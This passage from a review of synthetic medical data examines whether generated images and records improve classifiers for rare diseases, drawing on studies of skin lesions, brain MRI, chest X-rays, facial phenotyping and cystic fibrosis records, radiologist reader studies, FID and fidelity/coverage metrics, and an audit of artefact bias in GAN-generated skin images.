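A fair test trains every version of the classifier on the same real patients and changes only what the developer adds. One version gets generated cases. Another should get a simpler method, because a developer who can match the gain without a generator has no reason to build one. The obvious alternatives are reweighting (a heavier penalty for each missed case of the rare disease), SMOTE for tabular data, and ordinary augmentation for images.

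All versions also need the same number of training steps. If a developer doubles the training set but keeps the same number of passes through it, the network gets twice as many updates, so an undertrained network would improve with almost any extra data.

The training and test sets must contain different patients, not just different images, and the test patients must also be kept out of the generator's training data. Developers can miss this kind of leak because many download a generator that someone else trained, possibly on the same public dataset their test patients come from. Demircioğlu's experiments with older methods showed that such a leak can raise measured performance by more than any genuine gain in the review.

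Training also involves chance, because the network's starting values and the order of the cases are random. Developers control this with a number called a random seed, and repeating the experiment with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. Studies should report results separately for each disease, with the number of test patients, because average performance can rise while performance on a rare disease falls. The last step is external validation.

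### Rare lesions of the liver and skin

Noriega Cedeño (2026), in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, credits Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues with an early demonstration that GAN images can help a classifier. Their 2018 experiment used CT images of 182 liver lesions: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 haemangiomas, which are benign growths of blood vessels. With ordinary augmentation alone, the classifier reached a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 88.4%. Adding synthetic lesions raised these to 85.7% and 92.4%. Comparing the results with ordinary augmentation was a good choice, and many later studies did not do so. However, the gain in sensitivity amounts to 13 lesions.

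*Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (Jiang, Subedar and Tickoo, 2026) used a much larger set of images, 25,331 photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion from the public dataset ISIC2019. Its diffusion model takes a real photograph, keeps the surrounding skin and generates a new lesion of the requested kind in the middle. A filter then discards images that look unlike the real examples of that diagnosis. The team split the photographs into five parts, trained both the generator and the classifier on four of them, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set.

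| Lesion | Real images | Sensitivity, real only | Sensitivity, with synthetic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus (mole) | 12,875 | 75.3% | 79.3% | +4.0 |
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 69.4% | 75.8% | +6.4 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 79.2% | 88.2% | +9.0 |
| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 52.7% | 66.8% | +14.1 |
| Actinic keratosis | 867 | 60.4% | 72.4% | +12.0 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 56.1% | 74.5% | +18.4 |
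| Vascular lesion | 253 | 87.6% | 96.5% | +8.9 |
| Dermatofibroma | 239 | 61.1% | 88.0% | +26.9 |

The gain for dermatofibroma, a benign skin nodule, is about 64 of 239 images, far more than chance would produce. The classifier also became better at recognising moles, although the team generated no mole images because moles were already the largest class. If the synthetic images had only made the classifier more likely to name a rare lesion, it would have mislabelled more moles.

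Better recognition of every lesion could mean that the classifier learned more about skin, or that the baseline, a single network with no ordinary augmentation, was undertrained. Average sensitivity across the eight lesions was 67.7% for the baseline and 80.2% with synthetic images, but Jiang and colleagues also report stronger methods. A combination of several networks reached 75.7%, and a method that used outside data reached 76.2%. The lead over the best alternative is therefore 4 percentage points, compared with 12.5 over the baseline. Jiang and colleagues mention no grouping of images by patient, so photographs of one lesion may appear in both the training and test sets. They also did not test the classifier on images from an outside hospital.

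Kua and Song came closer to a fair test, using two smaller medical datasets and four generators trained without outside data. One dataset had 6,306 training images of skin lesions in seven classes, the rarest with 72 images, and the other had 10,763 images of blood cells. They ran each classifier with three seeds and compared it with a version given the same number of ordinary augmented images. On the blood cells, two of the four generators raised accuracy in almost every setting, while the other two made little difference. On the skin lesions, most classifiers lost accuracy with most generators, and only one of the four classifier types gained consistently, with two of the generators. These scores measure overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the common lesions, so they could hide a gain on the rarest one. Still, the results show that developers can't count on a large benefit for skin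 images.

### Ten genetic disorders, with winners and losers

Some genetic disorders alter the face in recognisable ways, and software can suggest a diagnosis from a photograph, but photographs of patients with any one disorder are scarce. In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 1,847 photographs of people with ten such disorders into 1,289 for training and 558 for testing, with no patient in both sets. They then added up to 1,727 synthetic faces generated by a GAN. They tested two existing systems, one that uses only the face and one that also uses a short clinical description, and ran each with three random seeds.

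The face-only system's average accuracy rose from 89.2% to at most 90.2%, a gain smaller than its variation between random seeds. The average accuracy of the system that also uses text rose from 68.8% to 74.3%. The next table gives the change for each disorder, in percentage points, when the team added the whole synthetic pool.

| Disorder | Training photos | Test photos | Face only | Face and text |
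|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelia de Lange | 312 | 135 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| Williams-Beuren | 191 | 82 | −0.4 | +14.6 |
| Noonan | 145 | 62 | +3.2 | +5.9 |
| Kabuki | 144 | 62 | +2.2 | −1.1 |
| KBG | 125 | 54 | +3.1 | +16.0 |
| Angelman | 111 | 49 | −3.4 | −0.7 |
| Rubinstein-Taybi | 81 | 35 | −5.7 | −3.8 |
| Smith-Magenis | 71 | 31 | −4.3 | +12.9 |
| Nicolaides-Baraitser | 68 | 29 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| 22q11.2 deletion | 41 | 19 | +17.5 | +5.3 |

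In the system with text, diagnosis improved for seven disorders and worsened for three. In the other system, it improved for five and worsened for five. Diagnosis improved in both systems for four disorders. Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome, with 81 training photographs, was the kind of disorder that synthetic faces should help, but its diagnosis worsened in both systems.

Most of these changes are based on very few people. The 22q11.2 deletion has 19 test photographs, so a single photograph accounts for 5.3 points, the entire gain in the system with text. The results also varied widely between seeds. The 14.6-point change for Williams-Beuren syndrome has a standard deviation of 12.2. A clinic for one of these disorders can learn little from the average across all ten, and not much more from the result for its own disorder.

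The study has other weaknesses, most of which Liao and colleagues acknowledge. They chose when to stop training by looking at accuracy on the test photographs, which inflates the measured accuracy of every version. In the system with text, the enlarged dataset added 67% more training steps. The synthetic faces also had no clinical descriptions, so the mix of inputs changed along with the number of faces. The generator came from an earlier project and may have been trained on some of the test patients. The team looked for copies and found none, and the synthetic faces were no closer to the test patients than the real training photographs were. These checks make a serious leak less likely but don't rule it out.

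Liao and colleagues also tested reweighting, a simpler remedy than generating faces, on the face-only system. It made almost no difference to the baseline (89.2% against 89.3%), and synthetic faces added 1.0 point with or without it.

### Experiments that found no gain

In *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?*, Khan and Aslam (2026) trained a classifier on 5,600 brain scans, divided equally among glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. They then trained it again with 500 extra GAN images per group. Both versions reached 96% accuracy on the same 1,600 real scans.

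With the GAN images, the classifier misdiagnosed about as many gliomas as before, but it called more of them healthy. Out of 400 gliomas, a group that includes the most aggressive brain cancers, the first classifier called 39 meningiomas and 18 healthy. The classifier trained with GAN images called 31 meningiomas and 28 healthy, so ten more people with a glioma would be told they have no tumour. Khan and Aslam used a single seed, so the shift may be due to chance. Their GAN images were also blurred and measurably far from the real scans, and the groups were balanced from the start, so the experiment is weak evidence about better generators or rarer diseases. It is useful because it makes a matched comparison, testing both classifiers on one fixed set of real scans. According to Khan and Aslam, two earlier brain-scan studies that reported gains from GAN images did not do this.

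Noriega Cedeño used a better generator on a similar problem and checked the data first. The public dataset, with 5,000 training scans and 1,000 test scans, contained 104 training images that were exact copies of test images. Of these, 97 were meningiomas, and the test set had only 306 meningiomas. Tests on the dataset as published therefore partly measured whether the classifier had memorized images. After deleting the copies, Noriega Cedeño trained twelve GANs, one for each combination of diagnosis and viewing angle, and added their output to the training data for three kinds of classifier.

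The simplest classifier, a random forest, did not improve. A small neural network improved slightly, but the gains were not statistically significant after correction for testing many combinations. A larger network, trained with one synthetic image for each real one after a filter had removed some of the synthetic images, gained 1.02 percentage points in accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.54), or about ten more correct scans in a thousand. This is one of the more convincing gains in the field, since Noriega Cedeño matched the number of training steps and ran several seeds. However, the dataset did not identify patients, so different scans of one person may be in both the training and test sets.

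The pattern is similar outside radiology. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Medical Audio Classification* (2026) tested three generators on recordings of respiratory sounds. The baseline had an AUC of 0.745. A variational autoencoder gave 0.748, a diffusion model gave 0.746, and a GAN lowered it to 0.726. *Is Synthetic Image Augmentation Useful for Imbalanced Classification Problems?* (2025) concerns a competition to recognise rare, abnormally dividing cells in microscope images. The team generated 7,667 abnormal cells to balance the classes. Adding them slightly lowered one network's AUC and slightly raised its specificity. The paper attributes the lack of benefit partly to the size of the real training set, which fits the theory.

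### Tables of genes and blood fats

Most of this literature is about images, and there is less evidence on tabular data. Cusworth, Gkoutos and Acharjee (2024), in *A novel generative adversarial networks modelling for the class imbalance problem*, compared a GAN with SMOTE and random copying on "omics" data, which record the levels of many genes or molecules in each sample. Each comparison started with 40 to 120 samples of the larger class and 40% to 60% as many of the smaller one, a far milder imbalance than in screening for a rare disease. They trained 100 classifiers per method and tested them on a separate dataset.

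The best method depended on the data. On simulated gene data, SMOTE and copying beat the GAN throughout. On real measurements of liver tumours and nearby healthy tissue, the GAN did better in seven of nine comparisons, by 0.12 in AUC on average, but its AUC ranged only from 0.56 to 0.76. When the task was to tell breast-fed from formula-fed infants by their blood fats, every method had an AUC above 0.89 and the GAN trailed by 0.03.

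The GAN also outperformed SMOTE on liver tissue partly because the comparison was unequal. The GAN had first learned from a second liver dataset of 445 samples, which SMOTE could not use. A simpler GAN without this pretraining did worse in most comparisons, with an average difference of 0.08. Cusworth and colleagues also tried several GAN settings, chose the one that scored best on the final comparison data, and compared it with SMOTE. When they selected the genes by a different method, every technique scored below 0.60. They report no classifier trained on the unbalanced data, so their study cannot show whether any kind of balancing helped. The larger studies of clinical tables, which used SMOTE and copying, mostly suggest that balancing does not help.

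The GAN's AUC on the liver data also varied much more from run to run than SMOTE's, with a standard deviation of at least 0.06. A developer who trains the GAN only once could easily get an AUC that far above or below its average.

### Patients at other hospitals

Classifiers often perform worse at hospitals with different scanners or patients. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested whether images generated by diffusion models reduce this loss for tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They generated equal numbers of images for each sex, age group or hospital but kept every disease at its original frequency. This avoids the inflated risk scores that balancing the diseases would cause.

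Their comparison meets more of the conditions for a fair test than most. They repeated each experiment five times and trained all the X-ray and skin classifiers for the same number of steps. On both types of image, they compared their method with alternatives including ordinary augmentation and focal loss, which gives more weight to cases the network classifies poorly. On the skin images, they also compared it with reusing images from the under-represented group.

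The cleanest experiment used chest X-rays. The team trained the generator and the classifier on 201,055 X-rays from one collection and tested the classifier on 17,723 from another that was not used in training. Adding generated images raised the average AUC for five conditions by 5.2% in relative terms and shrank the gap in AUC between men and women by 44.6%. The gains were smaller at the original hospital than at the new one.

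In the tissue samples, the task was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Hospitals stain such samples differently, which can make a classifier less accurate at a hospital not used in training. At such a hospital, training with synthetic images and random colour changes gave an accuracy 48.5% higher than training with no augmentation, but only 3.2% higher than training with the colour changes alone. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the colour changes, which need no generator. The synthetic images helped most when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled samples from each of two hospitals, they recovered performance that other methods reached with a hundred times as many, though the generator also used 1.8 million unlabelled samples.

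The most striking gains were in skin cancer diagnosis. When the training data held at most 100 images of one sex, synthetic images raised sensitivity for three skin cancers by 27.3% in relative terms for patients like those in the training set and by 63.5% for patients in Australia. The Australian data were new to the classifier, but the generator had already learned from unlabelled Australian images. A hospital could legitimately do the same with its own unlabelled archive. The result does not show what would happen at a hospital that had supplied no images.

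Later studies have mostly stayed with chest X-rays. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image generator to X-rays and report that both improved. The broadest follow-up is *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, by Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025). Their generator works from a written description that includes the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, and they used it to make 565,154 X-rays with far more images of under-represented groups. They trained classifiers in four ways and measured the AUC at the hospital that supplied the 66,000 real training images and at four others.

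| Test data | Real only | Synthetic only | Both mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (source of the training data) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing real and synthetic images, as most developers do, did not improve results at the home hospital or on VinDr, and improved them by about 0.03 on the other three datasets. Training first on synthetic images and then on real ones gave the best results on every dataset, though its lead over mixing was negligible on CheXpert. A classifier trained in this order with fewer than 10,000 real images matched one trained on all 66,000. The gap in missed diagnoses between demographic groups also narrowed by 19.3%.

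Training on synthetic images alone beat training on real ones on three of the four outside datasets, contrary to the review's general finding. The generator is probably the reason. Moroianu and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a huge collection of ordinary pictures. They then discarded X-rays whose apparent age, sex or ethnicity did not match the description, as judged by classifiers trained on other real images. Both steps brought in outside information. None of their four strategies began with training on real chest X-rays from other hospitals, so the experiment does not show whether a developer with access to such images needs the synthetic ones.

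### How many synthetic cases for each real one

Of the 160 studies in the review, 110 reported the ratio of real to synthetic images. One synthetic image per real image was common, and some studies used two, five or ten. No single ratio was best across the experiments that varied it.

Moroianu and colleagues found that gains from mixing levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images, or five for each real one. With the facial photographs, the face-only system did about as well with a quarter of the synthetic pool as with all of it, while the system with text was still improving when it had used the whole pool. The skin-lesion study started with enough synthetic images to give every diagnosis as many images as moles had, which meant about 53 for each real dermatofibroma image. A small fraction of these produced most of the gain, and performance was best when the filter kept between 20% and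 60%. These results roughly match the theory in *Beyond Real Data*, although the point where the gain fades differs widely between datasets.

Some experiments replace real images with synthetic ones instead of adding to them, so they do not test whether extra cases improve diagnosis. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* describes classifiers for acute leukaemia trained on sets in which synthetic microscope images replaced real ones in steps of 10%. Performance on real patients stayed stable as the synthetic share grew. This approach could help a hospital that cannot share its real images, but it gives no reason to expect better diagnosis at the hospital that has them.

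Babu, Mulay and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Synthetic Data for Clinical AI*, also replaced real scans with synthetic ones, and they present their results as evidence about clinicians' trust. They trained a model to outline brain tumours, using 1,000 scans and varying the synthetic share from none to all, then tested it on 251 real scans and synthetic copies of them. Its scores on the two test sets were closest when about half of the training scans were synthetic, and Babu and colleagues conclude that a balanced mix is crucial to trust.

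The conclusion does not follow, because a model trained equally on two kinds of scan should perform about equally well on both, and doctors care only about real scans. The experiment also varied only the proportion of synthetic scans, but the paper draws conclusions about their quality and diversity too. Each synthetic scan reused the tumour outline of a real one, so the synthetic scans added no new tumour shapes.

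Babu and colleagues computed five "trust factors", such as how consistent the model is across different parts of the tumour and how far its scores on real and synthetic scans differ. They calculated all five from Dice scores and did not ask any clinicians whether they trusted the model, so the study measured performance.

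## Reader studies and similarity measures: do generated cases look right?

Researchers who consult clinicians about generated images usually ask them only whether an image is real or generated. Of the 160 imaging studies that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed, 50 used human readers and 101 used an automated score of image quality. Both methods measure how closely generated images resemble real ones, and both take fewer resources than training a classifier repeatedly. They are useful for judging training data only if more realistic images also train better classifiers.

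### How a reader study works

Researchers mix real and generated images, remove anything that reveals their origin, and ask specialists to label each one as real or generated. In a variant, the reader sees one real and one generated image side by side and picks the real one. If half the images are generated, a reader who cannot tell them apart is right about 50% of the time, which is the best possible result for the generator. A score far below 50% means that readers see a difference but misinterpret it, perhaps because the generated images look cleaner than real ones.

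The mix of real and generated images affects a reader's score. If a test has 20 generated images and 10 real ones, a reader who calls everything generated scores 67%. Studies therefore need to report accuracy on real and generated images separately.

Small tests also produce scores near 50% by luck. A reader who guesses on 20 pairs will get between 6 and 14 right (30% to 70%) about 96% of the time. A reader who can pick the right image 65% of the time will get 11 or fewer right in about one test in four, which looks like guessing. Adding readers helps only up to a point, because they all judge the same few images.

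### Chest X-rays with wavy ribs

In *Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, Segal, Rubin and colleagues (2021) trained a GAN on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They used progressive growing, in which the networks start with images of 4 by 4 pixels and double the resolution each time training stabilizes, here up to 1,024 by 1,024.

Eight radiologists, three fully qualified and five in training, tried to tell real X-rays from generated ones. They marked the real images in six grids of six X-rays and picked the real image in each of 20 pairs. They called real X-rays real 73% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 82%) and, according to the paper, called generated ones real 61% of the time (51% to 70%). In the pairs, they chose correctly 71% of the time (55% to 86%). Most of those who commented had noticed the bones, and the generated ribs tend to undulate.

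Segal and colleagues also report an overall error rate of 33%, which is inconsistent with their other figures. Readers who rejected 27% of the real X-rays and accepted 61% of the generated ones would be wrong about 44% of the time. The error rate would be 33% if they rejected 61% of the generated X-rays and accepted 39%, which also fits the readers' score on the pairs better. The paper may have mislabelled the 61%. If so, its statement that generated X-rays passed as real more often than chance is wrong.

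The test also favored the generator, because the radiologists saw the X-rays in an online form at 260 by 260 pixels, about 6% of the pixels the GAN had produced. Small flaws disappear at that size.

### Brain scans, pacemakers and newer generators

*Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation* tested whether hospitals could exchange generated images instead of patients' scans. It compared two GANs on chest X-rays with 14 kinds of finding and on brain CT slices with five kinds of haemorrhage. The generated brain slices, at 256 by 256 pixels, looked much like real ones, and in a large reader study, trained radiologists' accuracy in telling real from generated images was close to chance.

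The chest X-rays, at 512 by 512 pixels, also looked nearly real except when they included a tube, a pacemaker or a defibrillator, which the GAN could not draw properly. Segal's GAN had similar trouble. Pacemakers, catheters and heart monitor leads were mostly missing from its X-rays, and some appeared half-formed.

By 2026 the generators under test included general-purpose chatbots. Tordjman (2026) tested X-rays from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from RoentGen, a diffusion model built for chest X-rays. Seventeen radiologists from 12 centres in six countries reviewed 264 images, half of them synthetic, as Iversen (2026) reported in *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*. Before they were told that the set contained fakes, only 7 of the 17 noticed, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once told, they distinguished real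 from synthetic images with 75% accuracy on the GPT-4o set (68% to 81%) and 70% on the RoentGen set (62% to 78%).

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, lists the signs of a synthetic X-ray as too much symmetry between left and right, an even grain over the whole image, odd soft tissue and very smooth bone. Radiologists with more years of experience were no better at spotting the fakes, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

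Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh tested far more readers on far fewer images. They showed 182 radiologists 10 real images and 20 from a version of Stable Diffusion given extra training on medical images. The radiologists recognised 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the real ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. Accuracy was 91% on X-rays, 88% on ultrasound, 77% on MRI and 70% on CT, but each of these figures is based on only a few of the 30 images.

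The images also differed in how convincing they were, which the average does not show. Only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing fake, a CT scan of the head. A developer who generates thousands of images will get some this convincing and others that every radiologist recognises as fake.

These scores also apply only to the generator tested, and generators change quickly. By July 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues were testing radiologists on chest X-rays from the newer models gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview (*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, 2026).

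### A convincing image can still mislead a classifier

Cronshaw and Williams concluded that generated images "could be successfully used for tasks such as model training". Their experiment gives little support for this, because they trained no model and a reader study does not measure several things that matter in training.

A test of realism does not check whether a generated image has the correct label. A radiologist can judge that an X-ray looks real without judging whether it shows pneumonia. Segal and colleagues made X-rays of a chosen disease by starting from random numbers and adjusting them until a classifier scored the resulting image above a threshold for that disease. The label therefore came from the classifier, which had been trained on labels that another network produced. A lifelike X-ray of healthy lungs could enter the training set labeled as emphysema.

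Labels can go wrong in a less visible way when real cases are few. In the data-sharing study, GANs trained on few images per finding began to mark the finding in ways that do not occur in real patients. A classifier trained on such images can learn the mark instead of the disease. The usual comparison hid this problem because, as the number of real images per finding fell, the classifier trained on generated images did better relative to the one trained on real images, which looks like improving quality. The team attributes this relative improvement to overfitting. It advises developers who need the best performance to leave rare findings out of the GAN's training, but most developers in this field want a generator because of rare findings.

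Networks can also pick up differences that people overlook. In Tordjman's study, GPT-4o recognised its own X-rays with 85% accuracy and GPT-5 with 83%, compared with 75% for the radiologists, although two other models reached only 59% and 56%. Suppose a developer balances the 8,000 training patients of the earlier example by adding 7,840 generated ill patients and no generated healthy ones. A classifier that learned only to call every image with the generator's grain ill would be right on 99.5% of the training set, but it would label every real patient healthy. Generating some healthy patients as well removes most of this shortcut.

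A set of convincing images can also underrepresent disease. Segal and colleagues ran one classifier on the real collection and on over 130,000 generated X-rays and compared how often it found each condition. X-rays with no finding were too common in the generated set, and most diseases were too rare, especially emphysema and pleural thickening, whose signs can be very fine. Segal and colleagues suspect that the GAN lost these signs for the same reason it lost the catheters.

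Images that fail a reader study can still be useful for training. Segal's generated X-rays had wavy ribs, and radiologists picked the real image in most pairs. Yet a classifier trained only on the generated X-rays did fairly well on real ones, though not as well as one trained on real X-rays. Its AUC was 0.941 for oedema and 0.851 for atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), compared with 0.985 and 0.923 for the classifier trained on real X-rays.

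### Fréchet inception distance

The best-known automated score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A network called Inception, trained on a large collection of everyday photographs named ImageNet, turns each image into a long list of numbers that describe its visual features. The FID compares the lists for the real images with the lists for the generated ones:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

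Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary, individually and together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula becomes $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A lower score is better, and zero means the averages and the variation match.

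Matching averages and variation is a weak requirement. Suppose half of all real tumours measure 10 mm and the other half 30 mm, so the mean is 20 mm and the standard deviation is 10 mm. A generator that draws sizes from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a distance of zero. Yet 38% of its tumours measure between 15 and 25 mm, a size no real tumour has, and 2% have a negative diameter. Inception computes many features, so an error like this might show up in another feature, but the formula can't detect it from the mean and standard deviation of tumour size.

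The other concern is that ImageNet's photographs look little like chest X-rays. Segal and colleagues tested whether the score still works on X-rays by computing it between groups of real ones.

| Comparison | FID |
|---|---|
| Two similar halves of the real collection | 0.53 |
| No finding vs nodule | 6.22 |
| Men vs women | 7.87 |
| **Real vs generated X-rays** | **8.02** |
| No finding vs fibrosis | 9.72 |
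| No finding vs consolidation | 42.45 |
| No finding vs oedema | 59.40 |

Inception separated diseases it was not trained on and placed related diseases close together. Segal and colleagues conclude that the score is probably usable for chest X-rays and that 8.02 is similar to what this kind of GAN achieves on other high-resolution images.

The table also shows that the score rises sharply for diseases that cloud large parts of the lung but only slightly for a nodule, which may be an early cancer. The generated X-rays are further from the real ones than X-rays with a nodule are from X-rays with no finding. A generator could drop nodules entirely without much effect on the FID. If 5% of real patients have a nodule and the generator replaces them with healthy ones, the average features move by only 5% of the gap between the two groups. The first term of the formula squares that shift, so it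 is at most 6.22/400, or about 0.016, and the second term is also tiny. Their sum is far smaller than the FID between two halves of the real collection.

Bhattacharya, Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Evaluating the clinical plausibility of generative AI-Synthesized imaging*, that neither FID nor SSIM, the structural similarity index, captures diagnostic fidelity. SSIM has the additional problem that it compares two matching images region by region, and a generated patient has no real counterpart.

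### Fidelity, coverage and authenticity

A single number can't distinguish a generator that makes implausible cases from one that leaves out real ones. In 2021 Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues proposed three separate measures.

Fidelity is the share of generated cases that fall inside the region containing the most typical real cases, say 90% of them. Coverage is the share of real cases that fall inside the region containing the most typical generated ones. Authenticity is the share of generated cases that are not near-copies of a training patient. A generated case passes if the real patient closest to it is even closer to another real patient. Without the authenticity measure, a generator that returned its training data would look perfect.

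A generated set can easily have high fidelity but low coverage. Suppose ten real tumours have diameters of 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 30, 31, 32 and 50 mm, ten generated ones have diameters spread between 11.2 and 13.7 mm, and two tumours count as similar if they differ by at most 2 mm. Every generated tumour is similar to a real one, so fidelity is 100%. Only the six smallest real tumours have a similar generated one, so coverage is 60%, and the generated set contains no large tumours. In practice, researchers measure similarity over many features and usually base the threshold on the distance between neighbouring real cases instead of using a fixed value.

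The same thing happens with real patients. Muller, Zheng and Hayes (2022), in *Evaluation of the Synthetic Electronic Health Records*, trained four generators on the records of 3,184 people with cystic fibrosis, a rare inherited disease that damages the lungs. The generators were a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses records and rebuilds them, CTGAN, and two versions of DPGAN, which adds noise during training to protect privacy. The researchers removed exact copies of real records before scoring the rest.

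| Generator | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| DPGAN, little noise | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CTGAN | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| DPGAN, much noise | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Precision and density both measure fidelity. Recall and coverage both measure how much of the real variety the generator reproduces, but a few outliers inflate coverage less easily. The VAE generated very realistic patients, but by the coverage measure, more than half of the real patients had no close counterpart among them. CTGAN had the best recall but tied with the noisier DPGAN for the lowest coverage, probably because many of its varied records were outliers.

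### The PNAS tool and other statistical tests

In November 2026, statisticians from Virginia Tech and three other universities published a validation tool in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It combines statistics with computational topology, which describes an image by features of its shape, such as the number of separate pieces and holes. Healthcare in Europe published the universities' announcement as *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026).

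Topology could plausibly catch errors that an average over features would miss, such as a broken ligament, which changes few pixels but splits one piece into two. *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* (2022) trained GANs on images simulated from mathematical models. The output looked right even when enlarged, but some images had broken ligaments, which never occurred in the simulated originals.

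The PNAS team compared synthetic mammograms with real patients' data at different radiation doses. According to the announcement, the method let them assess how faithfully the synthetic images could replace human data in a trial. The announcement includes no score for the mammograms or error rate for the tool, so there is little evidence for the tool so far.

The tool also has a different purpose from the reader studies. Its developers want to let manufacturers test a new scanner partly on synthetic patients, and they are discussing a version with the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves such devices. Yulia Gel, one of the developers, wants trials on synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as trials on real people. A generator could meet that standard for a scanner trial without improving a classifier for a rare cancer.

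In an earlier test, a group that included researchers from William & Mary and Yale found systematic gaps between synthetic and real medical images, according to William & Mary's *Making medical images make sense* (2025). The group then designed a transformation that brings the synthetic images closer to the real ones.

### Similarity scores and classifier performance

Muller and colleagues also trained classifiers on the generated records to predict which patients would survive without a lung transplant. None had a higher AUC than a classifier trained on the real records. Of the four generators, the VAE had the best similarity scores and its records produced the classifier with the highest AUC, but the other three ranked differently by similarity than by AUC. The paper concludes that similarity appears to explain utility, but agreement on only the top generator out of four is weak evidence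 for that.

Even a generator that scored low on similarity could improve a classifier. CTGAN had the lowest precision of the four, yet adding its records to balance the classes gave higher accuracy than copying or discarding real patients' records. The gain came largely from recognising survivors, who were already about 80% of the patients. The VAE's records helped in the same way, partly because it had exaggerated the features of the smaller group, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. Distorting the data can therefore improve classification, but the risk scores will be inaccurate.

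The same gap between looking right and being useful appears with images. X-rays from the ChatGPT family of models fooled many of Tordjman's radiologists. But in *Comparing Real and ChatGPT-Generated Radiographs for Training Deep Learning Models*, a study of knee osteoarthritis, two models trained on real X-rays, one of them with ChatGPT images mixed in, did better on nearly every measure than a third trained without real X-rays. The AUCs of the first two differed only slightly, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

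The broadest test covers tabular data from scans. According to OC Academy's summary, researchers applied three generators to 50 public radiomics datasets and compared five quality scores with the change in a classifier's performance on outside patients. The scores and the changes were moderately correlated across all the results, but the correlation disappeared when each generator's results were analysed separately.

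Differences between generators can produce this pattern. Suppose generator A's datasets score about 0.9 and raise the AUC by 0.02 on average, while generator B's score about 0.5 and lower it by 0.01. Pooling them gives a clear correlation, even if A's best-scoring datasets help no more than its worst-scoring ones. The score might then help a developer choose between A and B. But a developer who has already chosen A can't use it to predict whether a particular set of generated tumours will improve a classifier, and has to train the classifier and test it on real patients.

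## Audits for inherited bias, copied patients and lost disease

Similarity scores and tests of the finished classifier each reduce thousands of generated cases to a few numbers, which can be good even when the data have a specific fault. An audit checks directly for a suspected fault, such as copied patients or a missing form of the disease. An ordinary test on real patients would expose some of these faults but miss others, however many patients it included.

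### Black frames around skin cancers

Photographs of skin lesions often contain rulers, hair, pen marks or a black frame. In ISIC, the public archive used in much of this research, frames appear far more often around malignant lesions than benign ones, so a classifier can learn to treat a frame as a sign of cancer.

In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) asked whether GANs pass on such patterns. They trained one conditional GAN on both kinds of lesion and a separate GAN on each kind. A specialist then marked the artefacts by hand in 6,000 real and generated images. The table gives the counts per 1,000 images.

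| Images | Frame | Ruler | Short hair | No artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, benign | 57 | 211 | 45 | 269 |
| Real, malignant | 251 | 287 | 51 | 141 |
| Conditional GAN, benign | 84 | 186 | 8 | 352 |
| Conditional GAN, malignant | 365 | 110 | 8 | 328 |
| Separate GANs, benign | 78 | 94 | 4 | 412 |
| Separate GANs, malignant | 381 | 41 | 16 | 289 |

Mikołajczyk and colleagues conclude that GANs amplify strong biases and weaken small ones. In their synthetic images, frames on malignant lesions became about 50% more common, short hair almost disappeared, and the rarest artefacts, such as dust, paper and dates, never appeared.

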